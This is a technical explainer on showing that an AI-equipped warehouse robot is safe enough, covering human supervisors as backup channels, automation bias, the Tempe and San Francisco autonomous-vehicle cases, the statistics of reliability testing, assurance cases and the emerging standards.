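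They also need to check whether a product follows it. If an all-clear from the cameras can shrink the scanner's protective field or switch it off, the cameras are part of the safety function, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

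## People as a backup for the robot

If neither the AI nor a simple channel covers a hazard, designers often rely on a person. For the fetching robot, that person is the supervisor with the emergency-stop button. The button and the contactors behind it can be rated PL e, but that rating doesn't account for the chance that the supervisor doesn't notice the danger or presses too late. To count the supervisor as a second channel, engineers need to know how often that happens when the AI has already failed.

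### Six percent, or anything from zero to twenty

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that testing an AI on its own reveals little about how safe a person and an AI are together. In Radpour's example, a laboratory researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%. Radpour multiplies the two rates and concludes that the pair misses 6%. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and misses half of the hazards, the same calculation gives 15%.

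Multiplying the two miss rates gives the rate at which both the researcher and the AI miss only if their misses are independent. Without that assumption, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20% (the Fréchet bounds), depending on how many of the researcher's misses the AI shares.

| Share of the researcher's misses that the AI also misses | Both miss | Improvement over the researcher alone |
|---|---|---|
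| 0% | 0% | Every hazard caught |
| 30% (independence) | 6% | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 12% | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 20% | None |

Radpour doesn't measure this share. The paper uses hypothetical miss rates and asserts that an advisory AI's errors are "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention, because a language model doesn't get tired or used to a hazard. That makes shared lapses less likely, but a person and a model can also lack the same knowledge. If neither knows that a certain powder can ignite from static electricity, being alert won't help them recognize the hazard.

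The paper does acknowledge that people who defer to an AI share its errors, and it calls for benchmarks that measure joint detection. It also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a factor of 1.8. Radpour's main point, that a mediocre AI can still make people safer, holds whenever the AI catches some of what they miss, but a safety engineer still has to find out how much it catches.

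In Radpour's example, the AI checks a person's work, while on a robot the person watches the AI work. Switching the roles doesn't change the product of the miss rates, but people may miss more when they only watch.

### How nuclear engineers count a second check

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate the reliability of human backups for decades, because operators and inspectors check each other's work. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft of the THERP handbook, gives an example with two neighbouring valves. A worker has to reopen both after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. If the chance of forgetting each valve is 0.01 and the two errors are independent, the probability of failure is 0.0001. But a worker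 who forgets one valve may well forget the one next to it, and if the worker always forgets both together, the probability is 0.01.

THERP has five levels of dependence between two actions. Each level has a formula for the chance that someone fails at the second action after a failure at the first. The formulas use $k$, the chance of failing at the second action when nothing links it to the first. The table applies these formulas to two checks that each fail once in 100 times.

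| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails after the first has failed | With $k = 0.01$ | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | $(1+19k)/20$ | 0.06 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | $(1+6k)/7$ | 0.15 | about 1 in 660 |
| High | $(1+k)/2$ | 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

All five formulas have the form $a + (1-a)k$, with $a$ equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. For two equally reliable checks, $a$ is the correlation between their failures. If the analyst assumes even low dependence, a second check makes failures at most 20 times rarer, however careful the checker is.

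Analysts choose a level of dependence by judging how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time. For the fetching robot, they might choose high dependence for a supervisor who watches the person detector's output on a screen, and low dependence for one who stands in the aisle and watches the floor.

The values of $a$ have little behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park show how to estimate $a$ from experiments:

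$$a = \frac{m - wk}{w(1-k)}$$

where $w$ is the number of trials in which the first action failed, and $m$ the number in which both failed. They applied this to student operators who were starting up a simulated nuclear plant. In eight pairs of actions, students who had failed at the first also failed at the second in 20% to 100% of cases, which suggests much more than low dependence.

These preliminary results may overstate the dependence. Each estimate relies on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Yang and Park also took their value of $k$, 0.001, from another method, although the students failed at the first actions in 6% to 33% of trials. If students would fail at the second action 20% of the time anyway, a 20% failure rate after an earlier failure shows no dependence.

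Under newer NRC guidance, analysts examine how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action. This approach suits robots well, because a detector that misses someone also fails to sound the alarm that would have alerted the supervisor.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

People are poor at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, observers watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The fetching robot's supervisor has a harder task. If people cross the robot's path five times an hour and the detector misses one crossing in 10,000, the supervisor has to step in about once every 2,000 hours, which is roughly a working year. Improving the detector makes these occasions rarer and gives the supervisor less practice.

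An automatic alarm can make matters worse, because people stop checking for problems themselves. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had never had an aid responded to 97% of the same events.

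Keeping people's eyes on the road doesn't make them a reliable backup either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 76 drivers on a test track in a car that steered itself almost perfectly. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary car or a garbage bag that it would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they knew that the system had limits, but 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected their car to avoid it.

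The best counts of joint errors come from medicine. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. Their error rates happened to be close to those in Radpour's example.

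| Colorectal endoscopy study | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Endoscopist wrong before seeing the AI's answer | 23% |
| AI wrong | 27% |
| Both wrong, if their errors were independent | 6% |
| Both wrong, as counted | 13% |
| Endoscopist wrong after seeing the AI's answer | 20% |

The endoscopists and the AI were both wrong twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The AI can't have influenced the endoscopists at that point, so the likely reason is that some clips were difficult for both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The final error rate was higher still, because the endoscopists often sided with the wrong answer. When only the endoscopists had been right, they abandoned their judgement in 36% of cases, and when only the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer in 23%.

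Across the seven studies, the clinician and the AI were both wrong between 1.0 and 2.4 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When the AI disagreed, clinicians gave up 9% to 36% of their correct judgements. The clinician and the AI together were more accurate than either alone in only three studies, including the one in the table.

These clinicians weren't watching a moving machine, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the error counts include false alarms as well as misses. A robot can also avoid some of the losses because the supervisor and the detector can each stop it without the other's agreement, whereas a clinician has to choose between two answers. But this protects a supervisor's correct judgement only if she presses the stop button, and she may hesitate if the screen shows an empty aisle.

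### Who looks first

In Campagner and colleagues' studies, the clinicians always judged first. Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models what could happen if the AI goes first in listing the hazards of a new product, such as a humanoid robot for elderly people's homes. In the model, a safety engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues, and an AI finds 65%. If their misses were independent, they would find 95% together.

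In the AI-first arrangement, the engineer reviews the AI's list. Siddique assumes that four effects reduce her ability to find what the AI missed:

| Effect | Remaining ability |
|---|---|
| The AI's list narrows the kinds of hazard she thinks of | 80% |
| She spends 70% of her effort checking the list | 30% |
| She doubts and drops some findings that aren't on the list | 70% |
| Her managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast | 60% |

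Multiplied together, these leave about 10% of her ability, so she finds only 8.6% of the issues that the AI missed. The pair then finds

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.086 \approx 68\%$$

of all issues, 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer alone. If she makes her own list first and the AI then suggests additions, the model gives 90%. If three engineers and an AI work separately and merge their lists at the end, it gives 88%.

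Siddique calls the model's values illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 90% and 88% results can't be meaningfully ranked, because the formula for separate work subtracts 12 percentage points for blind spots that people and AI share, and the person-first formula does not. The person-first formula also assumes that the engineer keeps everything on her own list, which is optimistic given how often clinicians abandoned correct judgements. Siddique says that reviewing the AI's list stops being a loss once the AI finds 74% of the issues, but the paper's formula puts that threshold at about 84%.

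The advice to let people look first is still sensible and easy to follow. If a supervisor has to approve the fetching robot's plans, the screen can show the plan and the scene first, then reveal the language-model reviewer's assessment only after the supervisor has decided. Live supervision is different from listing hazards at a desk, so designers would have to test whether this helps.

### Tempe: the operator as the remaining safeguard

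In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but doesn't classify her as a pedestrian |
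| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It changes the classification several times and discards her earlier path each time |
| 1.2 seconds | It registers an imminent collision, and a built-in delay holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator had been looking at a mobile phone and looked up about a second before impact. When the alarm sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The alarm came too late to act on, so the operator could only work as a backup by watching the road independently.

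Uber had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash. It had designed the one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking, and relied on the operator to intervene during that second.

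The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against operator complacency as contributing factors. An engineer who multiplied the software's failure rate by an attentive driver's would have underestimated the risk. The operator spent hours in a car that mostly drove correctly, and people tend to stop watching in those conditions.

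### San Francisco: everyone needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is right. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but the requests for confirmation spiked. Staff fell behind, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

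Stopping to wait is mostly a safe way for a car to fail, although it can become dangerous if the car blocks an ambulance. Unlike the Tempe operator, the remote staff weren't there to prevent collisions. But the case shows how one shared cause can overload a human backup even when nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time (invented figures). If the cars need help independently of each other, about 10 need it at any moment, and 20 staff are enough more than 99.8% of the time. But if a power cut makes 300 cars need help at once and each request takes one minute, the last car waits about 15 minutes. With ten more staff, it would still wait about 10 minutes.

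Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. It also planned to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This reduces the demand for help but also removes a human check, so the company needs evidence that the cars can decide safely on their own when to cross.

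If steam or a network fault stops several warehouse robots at once, one supervisor in a control room can't attend to them all immediately. The robots need a safe state in which they can wait without help, and they must not depend on a prompt answer from the supervisor to avoid hurting someone.

### Making a person a better backup

A supervisor who sees only the robot's camera feed, with the detector's boxes drawn around people, shares most of the detector's blind spots. She can't see someone hidden from the camera by a rack, for example. She provides a more independent check if she can see the aisle directly or through a ceiling camera, preferably before she sees what the detector has found.

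She also needs time to act. Suppose she takes 2 seconds to notice a danger and press the button. The fetching robot drives at 1 metre per second and needs another 0.4 seconds to brake, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. In those 2.4 seconds, the person covers 3.8 metres and the robot 2.2, so the supervisor can prevent contact only if the two are at least 6 metres apart when the danger becomes visible. The scanner can prevent it from about 1.5 metres. Someone who steps out between two racks is usually much closer than 6 metres, so engineers should not count the supervisor as a backup in such cases. She can help more with dangers that develop slowly, such as a robot setting off with a badly gripped load.

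Engineers can test a human supervisor's response as they would test any other channel. They can stage failures at unpredictable times, for instance by having the robot drive towards a dummy with its detector switched off, and count how often the supervisor stops it in time. If she fails in 6 of 60 trials, her measured failure rate is 10%, and her true rate is at most about 19% with 95% confidence. The engineers could then claim that her supervision makes collisions from this kind of failure at least five times rarer.

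The trials also keep the supervisor alert, so the figure applies only if they continue during normal work. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. The trials have to cover the end of a long shift as well as the beginning, and simultaneous requests for help from several robots if she supervises more than one.

A fivefold reduction is useful but small compared with what a performance level requires. For the detector that misses one crossing in 10,000, at five crossings an hour, this supervisor would reduce undetected crossings from $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour, which is still at the upper limit of PL a.

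## How much testing a reliability claim needs, and how the evidence is argued together

Sixty staged failures are enough to show that a supervisor catches most of what the detector misses. Showing that a robot meets PL d takes far more testing, because its rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours.

### The rule of three

If a robot has a constant rate of $p$ dangerous failures per hour, it gets through $t$ hours without one with probability $e^{-pt}$. To claim a rate below $p$ with 95% confidence, engineers need a test so long that a robot with a rate of $p$ or worse would pass it at most 5% of the time:

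$$e^{-pt} \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \geq \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

| Claim | Failure-free hours | One robot | Fleet of 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour (PL c) | 1 million | 250 years | 3 months |
| Below $10^{-6}$ (PL d) | 3 million | 750 years | 9 months |
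| Below $10^{-7}$ (PL e) | 30 million | 7,500 years | 7.5 years |
| $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ (the Siemens emergency stop) | 408 million | 102,000 years | 102 years |

A robot has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the PL d limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the test has to last 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

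Test hours also have to resemble real use. If a robot will work near people, an hour in an empty hall adds almost no evidence about its reliability. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists what a valid statistical test needs, including an accurate operational profile, test cases drawn at random from it, and a reliable way to judge whether each test succeeded.

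Engineers can save time by testing only the crossings. At five crossings an hour, 3 million hours contain 15 million. If a test rig could stage one every ten seconds, ten rigs running continuously would finish in about half a year. But the staged crossings would have to vary as much as those in the workshop, and a dummy repeating the same walk on a rail wouldn't provide that variety.

### Where testing alone runs out

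Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can show that software fails less often than $10^{-7}$ times per hour. For a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculate that 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

Fixing bugs as they appear can take too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a real program, whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

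Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause failures most often appear early, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing one improves reliability only slightly.

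They also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$. A robot that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of managing the next 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of managing the next million.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly for the highest integrity level, while another part acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

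The limit of $10^{-7}$ is also the upper edge of PL e, so by this argument testing alone cannot show that a system meets PL e. PL d lies just outside the limit, and a large fleet could demonstrate it within a year, but only after the manufacturer had sold the robots.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system's reliability before they test it, because they have reviewed the design, tested the parts and built similar machines. In a Bayesian analysis, they can include this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. But engineers can't justify a complete distribution, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior.

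Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target $\epsilon$. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. If no failures occur, that distribution has two points. With probability $\theta$ the system only just meets its target, which gives it the lowest chance of surviving the test that a good system can have. Otherwise, it only just exceeds the claimed limit $p$, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After $n$ failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

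$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues' main example is the claim that automated cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs 69 million such miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

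The next table does the same for PL d, with an invented target of $10^{-8}$ per hour. The column for one failure also needs a lowest conceivable failure rate, here $10^{-10}$.

| Starting point | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| 90% confident that the target is met | 0.75 million | 10.0 million |
| 50% confident | 3.0 million | 12.2 million |
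| 10% confident | 5.2 million | 14.4 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length, but a single failure then makes the test 13 times longer. The method allows that a good system may be almost perfect. Such a system would hardly ever fail, so one failure is strong evidence that the system is bad.

At a prior confidence of 95%, the formula requires no testing, so the source of that confidence matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest counting how many similar systems turned out to be free of safety faults, much like the count of faulty safety channels discussed earlier. After eight successes in eight earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for such records gives only a 90% chance that the next project will succeed. Developers of a new person detector don't have the decades of field records that a maker of safety scanners may have.

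Bloomfield and Rushby also propose spreading the testing over time, which they call bootstrapping. Assessors who start with 95% confidence that a system has no faults, and then see $n$ hours without a failure, can expect roughly $10n$ more failure-free hours. A company could test for 10,000 hours, then run 25 robots for a year, for 100,000 hours in total, and use that record to justify a fleet ten times larger. Critics object that the first customers are exposed to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethical as long as the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage. The method depends on the initial 95% confidence, which they don't think anyone can justify for a learned component.

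All these calculations treat one hour as independent of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find that, without enough initial confidence, a long run of successes eventually lowers the assessor's confidence. They also find that in some scenarios a record without failures supports a claim less well than a record with a few failures. These results are less surprising if one considers that a test that keeps repeating the same easy situation would also produce a record without failures.

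### Simulation and fleet records

Simulators can produce far more test hours than physical robots. When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulators can also concentrate on rare cases. Suppose the person detector fails only on people who crouch, and these make up one crossing in 1,000. Then 15,000 crouching crossings without a miss are as informative as 15 million crossings with the usual mix of people. This holds only if the detector has no other causes of misses. If it also misses people in fire-protection suits and the simulator has no such suits, the calculation leaves those misses out, however many crossings are simulated.

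Fleet records have the right operational profile, but they often don't show whether the robot acted correctly. A robot that fails to detect someone doesn't log the miss, and if the person steps aside, probably nobody else records it. When the robot stops, the log doesn't show whether it needed to. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation. They also found that when logs record failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms, even assessors who try to use them cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

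The fetching robot's designers could compare the scanner's detections with the cameras', save the video from every disagreement, and pay people to label it. They would still need to label a random sample of the remaining video, since the disagreements don't include people both sensors missed.

### Testing whether two channels fail independently

For automated cars, Gottschalk and colleagues found that showing a low enough dependence takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. The rule of three explains why this holds for any two channels. Suppose channel A misses a fraction $q_A$ of demands, and channel B also misses a share $s$ of those. Both miss on a fraction $s\,q_A$ of demands. Engineers can show that the share is below $s$ if A misses $3/s$ times and B catches every one of them. Collecting that many misses takes about

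$$\frac{3}{s\,q_A}$$

demands, which is exactly how many failure-free demands it takes to show directly that the pair fails on less than $s\,q_A$ of them.

The numbers below are for a camera path that misses one crossing in 1,000 and a scanner that misses one in 10,000, with five crossings an hour.

| Share of camera misses that the scanner also misses | Camera misses needed, none of them joint | Crossings | Hours of operation |
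|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 million | 600,000 |
| Below 0.01% (as expected under independence) | 30,000 | 30 million | 6 million |

If joint misses do occur, engineers can estimate their rate, but it takes about ten of them to know the rate to within a factor of two. (After ten events, the 95% limits are 4.8 and 18.4.)

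Butler and Finelli show that, with voting among three versions, the system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together. To show that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-9}$, engineers therefore have to show that every pair's joint failure probability is also below $10^{-9}$, and no formula removes that requirement.

They also describe how a test with no joint failures can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, there is a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. The testers might then assume the versions fail independently and claim a joint failure rate of about $10^{-10}$ per hour, when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. No test of feasible length can confirm independence in such systems, though it can refute it.

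Bloomfield and Rushby agree that nobody can feasibly validate independence, but add in a footnote that modest confidence in it is achievable. The first two rows of the table show what "modest" might mean. Testing to those levels takes even less time with staged scenes, because engineers don't have to wait for the 30 or 300 camera misses to happen by chance.

### What an update does to the evidence

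Test results apply only to the version that was tested. If the fetching robot's manufacturer retrains the person detector, the new network may do better on average and still miss someone the old one would have detected. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be a long period of use without a failure.

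Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record carries over. In their car example, version A has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed because the assessor's confidence in the engineering target applied to A and doesn't transfer to B.

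Their formula gives similar proportions for a robot at PL d that has completed its 0.75 million hours. At 99% confidence, a new version needs about 0.2 million further hours, which a fleet of 1,000 robots would collect in 19 days. At 80% confidence, it needs 1.9 million, which would take the same fleet almost six months. A company that updates its software every month could finish these hours before the next update at 99% confidence, but not at 80%.

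The National Academies conclude that systems in open environments have to detect unfamiliar situations, collect data on them and retrain, because new kinds of object will keep appearing. Each retraining of a learned component adapts the robot better to its surroundings but makes its earlier test results less relevant. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by freezing the simple safety channel and updating only the rest. However, those updates can still change the situations the safety channel has to handle, as when a new planner sends the robot down the narrow aisle twice as often.

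### An assurance case for the fetching robot

Engineers bring all this evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a top claim supported by smaller claims, which are supported in turn by evidence such as tests, calculations or proofs. In the version they prefer, reviewers look for doubts, often called defeaters, and the case is finished only when no remaining doubt could overturn it.

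For the fetching robot, the top claim might be that in this workshop, with this software release and at most five crossings an hour, the robot exposes someone to a collision less than once in a million hours. The claims below could support it. Their evidence is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt on record |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner channel stops the robot for anything in the protective field | A PL d certificate and measured stopping distances | The navigation software may be able to shrink the field |
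| Everyone in the robot's way enters the field | A survey of the workshop | People lean into the aisle above the beam |
| The camera path misses at most one crossing in 1,000 | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss | Winter overalls were not included |
| The scanner catches at least 99% of the people the camera path misses | 300 staged camera misses, all caught by the scanner | Only 12 of the scenes were in the narrow aisle |
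| The supervisor stops at least 80% of the robots that fail to react | 60 staged failures, 6 of them missed | All trials took place in the morning |
| The release in use is the one the engineers tested | Version records | The planner receives monthly updates |

The independence claim in the fourth row is too weak to support the top claim. If there are five crossings an hour, the camera path misses one person in 1,000, and the scanner shares 1% of those misses, joint misses could occur $5 \times 10^{-5}$ times an hour, which is in the range for PL a. To reach $10^{-6}$, the engineers would have to show that the scanner misses fewer than one in 5,000 of the people the camera path misses. That takes 15,000 staged scenes without a joint miss.

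They could instead give the cameras no credit and rely on the scanner's own rating. That works only for people the scanner can detect, so whether the case holds would depend on the doubt in the second row. Suppose, as before, that one person in 1,000 leans in above the beam and the camera path misses one in 50 of those people. At five crossings an hour, that is $10^{-4}$ misses per hour, 100 times the limit in the top claim. A second scanner at chest height would strengthen this case more than a year of additional camera tests.

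Doubts about individual claims also add up. If the top claim needs six claims to be true and the engineers are 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that people combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. Even when they formally combined a good development record with a long clean test, the result was only somewhat stronger than either alone. An assurance case doesn't remove that limit, but it makes a weak claim, such as the one in the fourth row, easier to find.

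### Understanding the design or measuring the component

Aircraft makers claim failure rates of $10^{-9}$ per hour, and the safety record of airliners supports them. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Engineers who can explain why each requirement holds gain confidence that the design contains few or no faults, and a moderate amount of testing then adds strong support for the claimed rate. This approach doesn't work for learned components, because nobody can explain in enough detail why a network with millions of weights finds a person in an image.

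Engineers want to trust AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, the last of which they can fully understand. This is difficult for perception, because a guard without AI reacts late and crudely, while a guard that recognises people has the same weakness as the system it guards. As a compromise, engineers put a second, different AI system between the main system and the simple guard. This second system adds little to the safety argument, but it keeps emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate.

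They also suggest using several simple guards, each suited to one kind of situation, and a trustworthy detector that selects the right one. For the fetching robot, the safety controller could use floor markers to detect when the robot is entering the narrow aisle, then select both the smaller protective field and the lower speed.

Others try to assess the learned component itself. With AMLAS, a method from the University of York, developers build a safety argument for the component as they work from safety requirements through data collection and training to verification and deployment. Reliability models based on operational profiles estimate the component's overall failure rate. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and, as in Burton's formula, weight the failure rate in each region by how often inputs from that region occur. Dividing and weighting the inputs this way is especially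 hard for camera images.

The National Academies take a middle position. They agree in their report that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. But they want developers to redesign the components to reach a verified accuracy in every scenario. They also recommend a separate verification team that collects its own data, which would help against the shared blind spots that come from using a single dataset.

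The number of trials needed to verify every scenario grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as crouching, steam or low sun, make 1,024 combinations. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each combination takes about 3 million trials in total, and that rate is still far from PL d. According to the report, some assumptions also can't be checked before deployment, in particular that the training data vary in all the ways that unfamiliar inputs will.

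Like the case for modular guardrails, Bloomfield and Rushby's case is strongest for hazards that a distance sensor can measure. For other hazards, such as a person above the sensor's beam or a badly held knife, assessing the learned component may be the only option. That assessment can support claims of perhaps one failure in hundreds or thousands of demands.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

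No finished standard explains how machine builders should assign a performance level to a learned component. The main published guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

ISO and IEC are working on a fuller document, TS 22440. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, so it leaves open the dispute over whether AI may perform a safety function. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains application examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

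ISO 25785-1, a standard specifically for robots that have to balance, is reportedly planned for 2028. Until it appears, makers of humanoids have no agreed way to rate a stop that depends on balancing software, a problem Ding and colleagues ran into.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, already requires a safety case. The National Academies cite its third edition, from 2023, which added autonomous trucks. The standard also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim in the case still holds. For example, if the fetching robot's case assumes at most five crossings an hour, the robot can count them and report when there are more. Car makers also have ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the two main automotive safety standards to AI, as Salako and Muhammad explain.

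The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether that includes a person detector whose weights don't change after it leaves the factory.
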